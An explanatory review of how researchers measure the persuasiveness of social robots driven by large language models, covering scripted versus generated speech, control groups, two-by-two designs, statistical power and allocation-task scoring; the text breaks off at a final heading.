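# Measuring how persuasive social robots powered by large language models are

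## Social robots, language models and the study of persuasion

A social robot is built to interact with people through speech, gesture and gaze. It is useful for the interaction itself, rather than for physical work such as lifting patients or moving boxes. Studies often use two humanoid robots, SoftBank's Pepper and Aldebaran Robotics' NAO. Researchers have tried social robots as health coaches, teaching aids and shop assistants, and most of these jobs involve some persuasion. A robot health coach, for example, needs to persuade people to follow its advice.

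Experiments on persuasive robots began to appear in 2005. For most of the time since then, they used scripted robots, whose every line a person wrote before the conversation started. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that generates language in reply to what it is given. In an LLM robot, the model composes the lines during the conversation. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) dates the first studies of LLM robots to 2023. Some papers, including that one, call them generative social robots.

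### One turn of conversation

For their own pilot study, Vonschallen and colleagues connected a Pepper robot to GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI. Suppose a participant has 100 Swiss francs to divide among three invented charities, and tells the robot that she will give 60 to a school project, 30 to a clinic and 10 to a forest. Pepper's microphones pick up her speech, and Google Speech-to-Text transcribes it. The LLM receives the transcript along with a system prompt, the standing instructions that researchers write in advance. The system prompt described the robot's role and the laboratory setting, listed the available gestures and laid out the order of the session. It also included an instruction to always argue, without compromise, for the option to which the participant had given least, in this example the forest.

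The model then writes a reply, in this case an argument for the forest. It can also trigger movements stored in Pepper's software, such as "bow", "explain" and "wink". A speech synthesizer turns the text into a voice, and the motors carry out the gesture.

The model received information about the participant only as text. It had no access to what Pepper's cameras recorded, so it could not adjust its argument in response to a frown or a glance at the door. A transcript also loses most of the doubt that a person's voice can convey in a word like "maybe". The system takes a few seconds to respond and sometimes transcribes speech incorrectly, which can affect what people think of the robot.

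Researchers write the system prompt, but the LLM generates the sentences. Its output depends partly on chance, so two participants who divide their money in the same way may hear different arguments for the forest. Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel (2026), in *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*, regard this as a change in how the field has to work. An experimenter can set a scripted robot's behaviour directly and observe how people respond, but can shape an LLM's behaviour only indirectly, through the information it is given.

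### What persuasion changes

Persuasion means changing a person's attitude, belief or behaviour through communication. Vonschallen and colleagues also include emotions in their 2026 definition. The outcomes need separate names because one can change without the others.

In the forest charity example, a belief is something the participant holds to be true, such as that the charity spends most of its money on planting trees. An attitude is an evaluation, such as approving of the charity or finding it dull. A stated intention is her report that she will donate, and behaviour is the donation itself. A robot could convince her that the charity is well run without changing how much she gives. Another participant might move ten francs to the charity out of politeness to the robot, without believing anything it said about the charity. Researchers call a change of choice in the recommended direction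 compliance, whether or not the person's views have changed.

Some experiments measure behaviour directly. *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice* examined how much people donated after a robot gave them moral advice. People donated more after advice based on Confucian role ethics, which derives duties from a person's relationships, than after advice based on deontological ethics, which derives them from rules. This result does not show whether anyone's moral views changed.

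### Random assignment and the hidden operator

To find out whether a robot caused a change, researchers run a randomized experiment. They randomly assign participants to versions of a session that differ in one respect, such as whether the robot looks at the listener. With enough participants, the groups will be roughly similar in traits such as trust, stubbornness and prior knowledge. If their outcomes then differ by more than chance would usually produce, the difference between the sessions is the likely cause. Comparing a robot that looks at the listener with one that doesn't can therefore show the effect of gaze, but not how much either version persuaded people overall.

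In most of these experiments, a hidden person controlled the robot while participants took it to be autonomous. This is called the Wizard of Oz method, after the man behind the curtain in L. Frank Baum's story. *Persuasive Robots Acceptance Model (PRAM)* (Ghazali, Ham and colleagues, 2020) describes one such setup. The experimenter sat in a control area next to the room, followed what the participant did and chose when to trigger the robot's next scripted line. When a participant held an envelope up to the robot's camera, the robot thanked them two to four seconds later.

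Using a hidden operator to control the robot is convenient because the robot never misunderstands anyone and all participants hear closely matched advice. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how a robot performs when it has to listen and reply by itself. Vonschallen and colleagues based their Pepper study on the charity task from Ghazali's group, but dropped the hidden operator because remote control cannot show how an autonomous robot behaves.

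### What scripted robots had shown

Much of the early work examined how robots delivered their messages. In *Designing persuasive robots*, Chidambaram, Chiang and Mutlu (2012) varied a robot's vocal and nonverbal cues and found that people followed its suggestions more when it used nonverbal cues.

Ham, Cuijpers and Cabibihan (2015), in *Combining Robotic Persuasive Strategies*, tested whether combining such cues makes a robot more persuasive. They filmed a professional actor telling Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, then programmed a NAO robot to copy the actor's gestures and gaze, using head turns for gaze because NAO cannot move its eyes. Sixty-four people, sitting in pairs, heard the robot tell the story in under three minutes. The robot either gestured or kept still, and either looked at the two listeners in turn or stared at a point between them. Afterwards each person rated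 the lying boy on nine scales from −3 (such as "bad" or "wrong") to +3 (such as "good" or "right"). A lower rating meant that the story had better persuaded the listener of its moral about lying.

| Average rating of the lying boy | No gestures | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Robot did not look at the listeners | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Robot looked at the listeners | 0.45 | 0.07 |

Overall, the robot was more persuasive when it used gaze. People it looked at gave the boy 0.26 on average, against 0.61 from the rest. Gestures had no overall effect because their effects with and without gaze were opposite. Without gaze, gestures made the robot less persuasive (p = 0.01, meaning that if gestures made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in a hundred). With gaze, they seemed to make it more persuasive, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = 0.10).

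These figures come from 48 people, an average of twelve per version. Ham's group excluded another 16 whose impression of the robot's gaze did not match the version they had seen. Dropping people after random assignment can undo the balance it created between groups, but the researchers found the same pattern when they analysed all 64. Gaze and gestures had no detectable effect on how people rated the robot, including its likeability and intelligence. People's opinion of a robot may therefore be a poor indicator of how much it has persuaded them.

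That experiment measured attitudes towards a character in a fable, and participants didn't have to give anything up. Ghazali and colleagues instead studied donations of money, using SociBot, a robot that is humanoid from the waist up and has an animated face projected onto its head. Each of the 78 participants had five €1 coins to donate, one in each of five rounds. In every round, the participant opened a folder of envelopes representing different charities, and the robot recommended one in forceful terms, along the lines of "you have to select" this one. The experimenters paid the money to the charities that participants chose.

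The average compliance score was 3.12 out of five, which is hard to interpret because everyone met the same robot and there was no group without advice. The researchers had also reduced the charities' names to initials so that personal preference would not decide the choice, which left participants with very little reason to refuse the advice. Ghazali's group acknowledge this problem and suggest using real names in future studies. What the score counts is also unclear. They describe it in one place as the number of times people followed the advice and in another as the number of times they changed an initial choice to match it. If it was the former, and each folder held three charities, as Vonschallen's group describe the task, a person choosing at random would have scored about 1.7.

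The study mainly aimed to explain why people would accept a persuasive robot, but compliance was a poor predictor of acceptance. People who complied more often were no more favourable towards using the robot and no more inclined to use it again, although those who trusted it more did comply more.

Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos (2022) give the best summary of the field as a whole in *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots*. They reviewed 54 papers collected in an August 2019 search, before LLM robots existed. They sorted the features that researchers had tested into five categories. Effects were generally consistent for modality (whether a robot or something else delivers the message), interaction (capacities such as speech and gaze) and context (circumstances such as the difficulty of the task). For example, people relied more on a robot's advice when the task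 was hard. The results were mixed for social character, which includes a robot's apparent gender and how humanlike its personality is, and for persuasive strategies borrowed from human psychology, such as making a small request before a large one.

Even the categories with consistent results have gaps. Robots generally had more influence than pamphlets or machines without social features, but comparisons with animated characters on a screen and with human persuaders gave mixed results. Gestures showed only marginal effects, which fits what Ham's group found. Most studies (87 per cent) took place in a laboratory with a hidden operator, and about two thirds used artificial tasks, such as deciding what to take to survive in a desert or on Mars.

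Results in some categories may be mixed partly because researchers implemented the same idea differently. Three research groups used robots to try to reproduce psychologist Solomon Asch's experiment on peer pressure, in which people go along with a group that gives a wrong answer. The earliest attempt found no significant effect. Two later ones did, one after synchronizing the robots' behaviour and the other with a group of both robots and humans. Liu and colleagues conclude that how designers express an idea such as "peer pressure" or "credibility" in a robot's behaviour can matter as much as the idea itself, and that too few researchers had repeated each other's designs to separate the two effects.

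### Arguments and cues

Many researchers interpret such results through the elaboration likelihood model, a theory from social psychology about how people process persuasive messages. People who are motivated and able to think about a message take the central route and weigh its arguments. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness, the number of arguments or signs that other people agree. Attitudes formed by the peripheral route tend to be less durable. A robot can provide both arguments and peripheral cues, which include its voice, face and movements. In the fable experiment the story was the same in every version, so the differences must have come from the delivery. Delivery may also affect the central route, because a robot that looks at its listeners may get them to follow the story more closely. In another theory, the heuristic-systematic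 model, people can weigh arguments and use mental shortcuts at the same time, while the unimodel treats arguments and cues as evidence within a single process of reasoning.

In an LLM robot, the arguments come from a model that can also run on a phone, and many of the cues come from the body. When the robot changes someone's mind, either the model or the body could be responsible, so three questions need separate evidence.

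The most basic question is whether an LLM robot persuades at all, that is, whether people who talk to it choose or believe something different from what they would have without it.

Another question is whether generated speech persuades more than lines written beforehand. It might, because a scriptwriter has to foresee what a listener might say, whereas an LLM can respond to any remark as it comes. But an LLM can also respond to the wrong remark, or build a weaker argument than a careful writer would have.

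It is still unclear whether a physical body makes a language model more persuasive. In the scripted studies, robots were not reliably more persuasive than characters on a screen.

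## Which comparison answers which question

Suppose a participant gives 10 francs to the forest charity, talks with an LLM robot, and then gives 25. The experimenter can see the 15-franc rise, but not what this person would have given without the conversation, after a scripted one, or after hearing the same argument from a loudspeaker. To estimate each of these amounts, she needs a control group of other people, assigned at random, whose session lacks the feature she is asking about. Each of the three questions is about a different feature, so a control group for one usually doesn't help with the others.

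### Sessions without persuasion

To find out whether an LLM robot persuades at all, researchers need a group that hears no argument but answers the same questions at the same times as everyone else. The robot's effect is the average outcome among the people it tried to persuade minus the average in this group. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion this way in experiments where nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with chatbots about politics.

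Without this group, researchers can't tell how much of the change from before the conversation to after it would have happened anyway. Answers drift, partly through regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme answer gave it partly by chance, so their next answer tends to be less extreme. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) had this problem because it admitted only people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or more out of 100. After arguing with an LLM, people lowered their rating by 14.6 points on average. Those who instead chatted with it about firefighters, American medicine or cats and dogs lowered theirs by 1.4 points, so drift explains about a tenth of the drop.

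The allocation task can lead to the same error in the opposite direction. In the 12-person Pepper pilot, which had no such control group, the robot always argued for the option that had received the least. The lowest of several allocations is likely to rise a little when people allocate a second time, even if no robot tries to persuade them.

*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) shows why a persuasion study needs a baseline. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no policy questions before and after either chatting with a partner on Telegram or reading paragraphs the partner had written. The partner was a human or a GPT-4 bot. People in all four groups changed between 18 and 24 per cent of their answers, but no group simply answered twice. The researchers treated a confidence interval above zero as evidence of persuasion. But a share of changed answers can't fall below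 zero, and some people will answer a hard question differently the second time even if nobody tries to persuade them. Better evidence is that people changed their minds more often when the partner had initially disagreed with them. That looks like persuasion, although the pattern was less consistent among people who read the bot's paragraphs.

The control group should also talk with the robot, because meeting a robot is a novelty that may put people in a generous mood whatever it talks about. If the control group spends the same time with the same robot on an unrelated subject, the novelty is the same for both groups. The subject has to be unrelated because even a "neutral" chat about charities could influence people, which would hide part of the effect that researchers want to measure. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, even an LLM in a "non-directive"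 condition shifted people's opinions compared with no LLM conversation.

### Scripts, loudspeakers and screens

Testing whether generated speech persuades more than scripted speech requires a different control, in which the same robot uses the same voice and gestures but speaks lines that a person wrote beforehand. Both groups then hear an argument, so if they change by the same amount, generation has added nothing. This comparison alone can't show whether both robots were very persuasive or neither had any effect.

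To isolate the effect of the robot's body, researchers keep the model and its system prompt but replace the robot. If they replace it with text on a screen, any difference in persuasion could come from the robot's voice, face, movement or presence in the room. A loudspeaker with the robot's voice rules out the voice as an explanation. An animated copy of the robot that talks and gestures on a screen leaves little except physical presence to explain a difference.

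In practice, these substitutes rarely use only one channel. *Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared Pepper with a voice chatbot that also displayed its replies on a laptop. Participants in the audio group of *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) could also read a transcript as they talked. They changed their beliefs more than people in control dialogues did, which is evidence that the LLM persuaded them, but doesn't isolate the effect of voice.

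### Human persuaders

Many experiments compare an LLM with a person, which is the obvious benchmark for a clinic deciding whether a robot could take over some of a health coach's work. These experiments still need a control group that receives no persuasion. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, describe a propaganda experiment in which 43.5 per cent of people agreed with an article's thesis after reading a version by GPT-3, and about 47 per cent after reading one by a human. Those two figures alone don't show whether either article had any effect. Only 24.4 per cent of people who had read neither article agreed, so both were persuasive.

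The benchmark also depends on which humans the researchers recruit. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared each group of persuaders with a control group that had a neutral chat with an LLM. Ordinary online workers shifted attitudes by 4.7 percentage points, professional fundraisers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI models were more persuasive than all three groups, but a less persuasive system could be rated better or worse than humans depending on which group it was compared with.

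A win over humans also doesn't show why the model was more persuasive. In those experiments, the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then limited a model to human length and speed. Against coached debaters, the unrestricted model led by 4.1 points and the restricted model had no lead, so much of the advantage came from the amount of text and the speed of delivery. A robot and a human adviser differ in even more ways, including their bodies, their words and what the listener thinks of machines. Comparing them can therefore show which is more persuasive, but not which difference is responsible.

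### The two-by-two design

Researchers can study speech and body together by crossing them. Half the participants hear scripted speech and half hear generated speech. Within each half, some hear it from the robot and others from a loudspeaker with the same voice. This produces four groups, or cells. A fifth group has a session without persuasion.

Write GR for the average outcome with generated speech from the robot, SR for scripted speech from the robot, GL and SL for the same two kinds of speech from the loudspeaker, and C for the group without persuasion. The effects are then differences between means:

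- LLM robot against no persuasion: GR − C
- generated against scripted speech, in the robot: GR − SR
- robot against loudspeaker, with generated speech: GR − GL
- interaction: (GR − SR) − (GL − SL)

The interaction is a difference of differences. It measures how much more or less generated speech helps when a robot delivers it. In the charity task, the outcome is the average rise in francs given to the recommended charity. In an invented example, the group without persuasion raises its gift by 3 francs.

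| Average rise in francs (invented) | Scripted speech | Generated speech |
|---|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | 9 | 13 |
| Robot | 11 | 19 |

The LLM robot's effect is 19 − 3 = 16 francs, rather than the 19 that a before-and-after measurement would give. Generated speech adds 8 francs over scripted speech in the robot (19 − 11) and 4 from the loudspeaker (13 − 9), so the interaction is 8 − 4 = 4 francs. Comparing the robot with the loudspeaker gives the same interaction, because the robot adds 6 francs to generated speech (19 − 13) and 2 to scripted speech (11 − 9).

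A laboratory that compared only the LLM robot with the scripted loudspeaker would find a gap of 10 francs but could not separate its causes. In this example, generated speech alone adds 4 francs, the body alone adds 2, and combining them adds another 4.

The fable experiment by Ham's group also used a two-by-two design, and it found that the effect of gestures depended on gaze. The interaction was large, with a difference of differences of −1.06 points in the lying boy's rating. Testing gestures only on a robot that looked at people, or only on one that didn't, would have led to a misleading conclusion about gestures in general.

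If a robot's mere presence makes people give 2 francs more, GR − GL will include those 2 francs even though the robot's arguments didn't cause them. Researchers could subtract this effect by adding a second group without persuasion, one that chats with the loudspeaker, which would bring the total to six groups.

### Who wrote the words, and whether they adapt

The generated-versus-scripted comparison still combines two differences, authorship and adaptation. An LLM wrote one set of lines and a person wrote the other, and only the LLM's lines respond to the listener. If the LLM robot is more persuasive, its lines may have been better written, or it may have answered objections that the script ignored.

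In a third version of the session, an LLM writes the lines in advance and the robot recites them to everyone. Comparing this robot with one that recites a human script shows the effect of who wrote the lines, and comparing it with a live LLM robot shows the effect of adapting to the listener.

*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to produce such lines. The researchers asked ChatGPT to play a robot that encourages a patient to attend physiotherapy, and gave it the same four patient replies every time: the patient isn't in the mood, still isn't, has a sore knee, and may have the flu. The dialogues differed because the prompts gave the model different information, such as the patient's age. To compare the prompts, the researchers had observers rate how persuasive the agent seemed. A robot could also recite such dialogues to participants. It would need more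 than one, because a result based on a single script may only reflect how good that script was. Havin and Kleinman avoided this problem by giving each reader a set of paragraphs by a different author, or by an LLM with a different prompt.

A live conversation may differ from a prepared text by the same author in more ways than adapting to the person's replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that two models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message written by the same model, so authorship can't explain the difference. But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people may have changed their minds because they received more arguments, whether or not those arguments responded to what they had said.

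To remove the difference in length, the robot can generate its lines for one participant and later repeat them to another. Both hear the same words for the same time, but the lines respond only to the first participant.

*Digital chameleons* (2005) used this control for head movements. In virtual reality, an artificial agent presented an argument while either copying the listener's head movements with a four-second delay or replaying those of an earlier participant. The agent was more persuasive when it copied the listener, although its movements came from a person in both conditions. The effect of mimicry may be fragile. *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* reports a weak effect on rapport in one experiment and none in the next, though it didn't test persuasion.

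A robot's speech is harder to replay than its nods because it can refer to details specific to the original listener. If the robot says "since your sister is a nurse" to a man with no sister, the experiment is comparing adapted speech with speech that makes no sense. Researchers can reduce the problem by pairing people who made similar allocations, removing personal references, or replaying only the opening argument. Pairing similar people also makes the replayed lines fit the new listener fairly well, so the experiment will tend to underestimate what adaptation adds.

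A model can adapt to a person before or during a conversation. Costello and colleagues compared a full dialogue with a single message tailored to what each person had written about their belief. The single message was an estimated 79 per cent as persuasive as the dialogue, with a plausible range of 58 to 101 per cent. So once the model had the person's account of what they believed and why, the back-and-forth may have added a fair amount or nothing. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that giving models information about the listener, such as age, party or initial opinion, increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points on average.

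Researchers can also give a model information that the listener never volunteers. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot heart-rate and pupil data from the participant's headset and asked it to adjust its tone accordingly. The control conversations had neither the data nor the instruction, so the instruction alone could explain some of the difference. Giving the model another participant's heart rate would have kept the instruction and removed only the match with the listener.

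### How many people each comparison needs

A well-chosen control group is of little use if the experiment is too small. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, meaning that if there is no effect, chance will produce a "significant" result one time in twenty. They express the expected effect as d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

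n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance threshold, the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to detect a real effect four times out of five, and the 2 is there because both group means are uncertain. The formula gives about 63 people per group for what is conventionally a medium effect (d = 0.5) and about 390 for a small one (d = 0.2).

An interaction involves four uncertain means, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about 785 people per cell, or 3,140 in all, not counting a group without persuasion.

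Suppose the standard deviation in the invented charity experiment is 20 francs. The same experiment then needs very different numbers for different questions.

| Question (invented numbers) | Difference | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the LLM robot persuade? | 16 francs | 0.8 | 25 |
| Does generated speech help the robot? | 8 francs | 0.4 | 99 |
| Does the body help generated speech? | 6 francs | 0.3 | 175 |
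| Do body and generated speech reinforce each other? | 4 francs | 0.2 | 785 |

Robot experiments rarely have close to the number of participants that the lower rows require. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara (2022), in *Crisis Ahead?*, examined reviews of human-robot interaction research and found median sample sizes between 21 and 37 for a whole study. They expect most true effects to be small or moderate. The average effect in social psychology is a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to a d of about 0.43, and detecting it would require 85 people per group.

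Much of the reason is practical. An online chatbot can talk to hundreds of people at once, but a laboratory with one robot can run only one session at a time, and someone has to be there to greet the participant and restart the software. At an hour per session, as in the Pepper pilot, 30 sessions would be a busy week. At that rate, the 1,570 sessions needed for the two robot cells of the large design would take about a year, without holidays or breakdowns. Sharing the work between laboratories is also difficult because robots vary widely and are often proprietary or expensive, which *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces* gives as reasons why replications are rare.

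Small experiments miss effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 20 people per group, the observed d has to reach about 0.64 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.2, an experiment of this size will detect it only about one time in ten, and its estimate will then be more than three times the true size. This exaggeration is known as the winner's curse. Leichtmann and colleagues describe researchers who doubted their own results from 42 people and repeated the work with 140, 200 and 396 people, after which most of the original findings disappeared.

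A null result from a small experiment is just as hard to interpret. Darwesh and colleagues found no significant difference between Pepper and the voice chatbot, but with 30 people in each group they had only about an even chance of detecting a medium effect. Even 1,290 participants can be too few. Costello and colleagues compared seven variants with their standard conversation in an experiment of that size, and each comparison had 80 per cent power only for a difference of more than half that conversation's effect.

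Video studies are a cheaper way to plan live experiments. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) used online recordings of robot encounters to estimate how many people a live experiment would need, and arrived at 22 for one comparison. But that estimate is based on ratings of the robot's social intelligence. A change in donations could be much smaller, and detecting it could take far more people.

### Repeated measures and preregistration

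Laboratories need fewer participants if they test each person in several conditions. Some people are much easier to persuade than others, which adds noise to a comparison between groups. Comparing each person's outcomes across conditions removes much of that noise. The total number needed becomes 15.7 × (1 − r) ÷ d², where r is the correlation between a person's outcomes in the two conditions. With r = 0.5, detecting a medium effect (d = 0.5) takes about 32 people, compared with 126 in separate groups. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) justified a sample of 30 on similar assumptions. If the correlation is lower than assumed, the experiment will have less power than planned.

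Measuring opinions before the conversation also helps when each person takes part in only one condition, because analysts can adjust for each person's starting opinion. This reduces the required sample to roughly 1 − r² of its original size, where r is the correlation between opinions before and after. In *The AI's Poker Face*, that correlation was 0.94 in the control group, so about 46 people per group would be enough instead of 390. The reduction will usually be smaller, because persuasion changes some people's opinions a lot and others' hardly at all. In one of Costello and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of belief ratings rose from 15.6 before the standard conversation to 24.6 after it.

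Repeated measures are hard to use in persuasion studies because persuasion is meant to change people. Once a scripted robot has convinced someone to support the forest charity, an LLM robot can't be tested on that person's original opinion of the same charity. Wei and colleagues used a different topic for each of four conversations and varied the order in which participants met the versions of the chatbot with and without body signals. In this study of only 24 people, the signals raised ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness by 1.42 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 2.17.

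The researchers told participants about the sensors halfway through, and they couldn't reverse that order because participants couldn't forget what they had been told. The advantage then shrank to 0.33 points, perhaps because people knew about the sensors or because they were on their third or fourth argument with a chatbot. Repeated measures alone can't separate these explanations, but comparison with a group that was never told about the sensors could have. The 96 conversations also came from only 24 people, recruited through a university, so they are weak evidence of how other kinds of people would respond.

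Preregistration means publishing a study's hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and planned analysis before collecting data. Without such a plan, researchers can easily test several outcomes and report only the one that worked. Five independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that preregistration and advance power calculations, by then established reforms in psychology, had yet to spread to human-robot interaction.

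Preregistration makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction, but it doesn't make up for a small sample or a missing control group. Vonschallen and colleagues preregistered the Pepper pilot, but its 12 participants were too few for statistical conclusions. Havin and Kleinman also preregistered their experiments, but they had no control group that answered the questions twice without hearing from anyone.

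## Measuring whether a choice or belief has changed

The simplest outcome measure records whether a person followed the robot's recommendation. Ghazali's group used it in their five donation rounds, and it suits any either-or choice, such as whether to book a vaccination. However, it doesn't show how much a person's preference changed. Someone who was already wavering counts the same as someone who gave up a strong preference, and someone who almost switched is recorded as not complying. Because each choice gives so little information, researchers have to repeat the task several times. This is practical with short scripted exchanges but tiring with an LLM robot that holds a full conversation each time.

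### The allocation task

In an allocation task, a person divides a fixed amount among several options instead of choosing one. Vonschallen and colleagues introduced this version in their Pepper pilot. Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge is power?*, then used it online with 113 people, who typed messages to an LLM agent called Charlie that appeared in video clips as a Pepper robot. One of their scenarios works like this:

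1. The participant reads about three training programmes (cardio, strength and flexibility) and divides six hours among them.
2. The agent picks the programme that received the least time. If there is a tie, it chooses at random.
3. The agent argues for that programme in an open conversation, in which the participant can object or ask questions.
4. The participant divides the six hours again.

Promoting the option the participant gave the least to leaves plenty of room for an increase, and the agent never has to argue for something the participant already prefers. It also makes persuasion harder, since the participant probably likes this option least.

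The persuasion score is the change in the promoted option's share, divided by the largest increase that was possible:

persuasion score = (final − initial) ÷ (maximum − initial)

The maximum is the whole amount. If a participant raises cardio from 1 to 5 hours out of 6, the score is (5 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1), or 80 per cent. If she raises a charity's share from 10 to 20 francs out of 100, the score is (20 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10), or 11 per cent, although the amount has doubled. The score is negative if she reduces the charity's share.

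Counting how often people comply can suggest much more persuasion than the average score does. In the online experiment, people moved in the recommended direction in 45.8 per cent of conversations, but the average score was only 8.6 per cent.

Researchers can also divide the change by the initial amount, which gives an ordinary percentage increase. Which of two people changed more can depend on which of the two calculations researchers use.

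| Change in allocation | Percentage increase | Persuasion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 hours to 5 | 400% | 80% |
| 10 of 100 francs to 20 | 100% | 11% |
| 30 of 100 francs to 45 | 50% | 21% |

Going from 10 francs to 20 is a larger percentage increase than going from 30 to 45, but it gives a lower persuasion score. Converting a group's average from one measure to the other therefore requires knowing what each person allocated.

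The two studies by Vonschallen's group may have found nearly the same effect, although the Pepper pilot reported 32 per cent and the online experiment 8.6 per cent. The pilot's figure is the average percentage increase in the resources given to the promoted option, while the online experiment's is a persuasion score. If everyone in the pilot had started by giving the option 20 francs of 100, a 32 per cent increase would have brought it to 26.40 francs, which is a persuasion score of 8 per cent.

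### Changes that happen without advice

An option that starts with very little money has little room to fall, which creates a floor effect. If it starts with 10 of 100 francs, its score can range from −11 to 100 per cent. If people reshuffle their money at random, rises will therefore tend to outweigh falls.

Regression to the mean pushes scores in the same direction. A participant with no real preference among three charities might give them 40, 35 and 25 francs because she has to write something down. If she had forgotten these figures when asked again, she would give each charity about 33 francs on average. For the charity that first received 25 francs, that increase would produce a persuasion score of 11 per cent, even though nobody had argued for that charity.

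Most people remember their first answer and tend to stay close to it. Vonschallen and colleagues suggest that this makes the task a conservative measure of persuasion. They may be right, but the floor effect and regression to the mean push the results in the opposite direction, and the experiment can't show which influence was stronger because nobody reallocated without advice. The lack of this control group matters less for their main question, whether agents given more information persuade better, because the same biases should affect the results for every version of the agent about equally.

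A control group that allocates twice without advice lets researchers subtract the floor effect and regression to the mean. The software identifies each person's lowest option as usual, but the robot then talks about something unrelated. If this group's average score is 6 per cent and the group that heard the robot's arguments averages 15 per cent, the two biases should contribute about 6 points in both groups, so the advice accounts for the remaining 9.

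Subtracting the control group's score doesn't make a backlash easier to detect, because a participant irritated by the robot can take away only the 10 francs that the promoted charity already has. If the robot promoted a randomly chosen option instead, some participants would have more to take away, and the promoted option would no longer be selected for its low first answer.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group that didn't talk to an AI. In one of the experiments, run at Google DeepMind, people divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the British version) between a stable fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with an LLM that favoured one fund or read information cards, and divided the money again. Comparing the two groups removes drift in people's choices, but the cards also favoured one fund, so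 the comparison only shows how much more the model persuaded people than the cards did. The model's effect compared with no advice may be larger.

### When the robot names a figure

In the Pepper pilot, the robot suggested a specific change in 32 of 36 attempts, and in the charity task it always asked for ten francs more. People's answers tend to move towards a number they have just heard, which psychologists call anchoring. A participant's own first allocation can also act as an anchor, but it is present in both groups. A control group that gets no advice never hears the robot's figure, so subtracting the control group's score doesn't remove the anchoring effect of that figure. Researchers could measure this effect separately by showing another group the suggested allocation without any argument for it.

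The amount the robot asks for also affects what a score means. Someone who starts at 10 francs and does exactly as Pepper asks will score 11 per cent. A robot that asks for 40 francs more might get 20 from a person who is no more convinced. A low average can therefore mean that people resisted or that the robot asked for little, and researchers can't tell which unless they record the request.

Comparisons between system prompts have the same problem, because a prompt can change how the agent makes its request. Vonschallen and colleagues analysed 72 conversations from the online experiment. Agents prompted to be assertive and outgoing directly promoted a specific allocation in 48.8 per cent of messages, against 31.3 per cent for the other agents. If the assertive agents scored higher, the reason could be their personality or that they made specific requests more often.

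### Attitude scales

An allocation shows what people chose but not what they believe. To measure beliefs and attitudes, researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation.

A short scale can miss small changes. Wei and colleagues used a seven-point scale, and the rating stayed the same in 44 of the 93 conversations they analysed. It moved towards the chatbot's position in 37 and away from it in 12. They left out another three conversations because the person started at the neutral midpoint, so there was no opposing side for the chatbot to take.

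A scale from 0 to 100 is more sensitive, but researchers can lose that advantage in the analysis. Akbulut and colleagues counted a "flip" when someone who started on the opposite side from the model gave a rating that crossed 50. This method counts a change from 49 to 51 but not a much larger one from 5 to 45.

Some studies ask people afterwards how much they have changed. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) did this after people learned about sustainable behaviour from an essay, a chatbot or a game, and no participant reported a decrease. Wei and colleagues compared ratings from before and after each conversation, and found that people moved away from the chatbot's position in about one conversation in eight. The results may differ because the topics were different and Wei and colleagues' chatbot argued against opinions people already held. But people who are only asked afterwards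 may also misremember their earlier view, or feel awkward telling a researcher that the material put them off.

The average change in belief can hide people whose original belief grew stronger. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on transcripts from an experiment in which Costello's group had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories. Some who weren't persuaded were furious, including one who was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations may strengthen the belief they are meant to weaken. Researchers can check for this by reporting how many people's beliefs grew stronger and how many grew weaker, along with the average.

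Choices can also change while attitudes stay the same. In the Pepper pilot, people moved resources towards the options the robot recommended, but their ratings of the underlying topics, such as the importance of balanced nutrition, showed no sign of change. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest shift in attitudes, but the result is what one would expect if some of them followed the robot's recommendations without being convinced.

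### Imaginary francs, promised hours and real money

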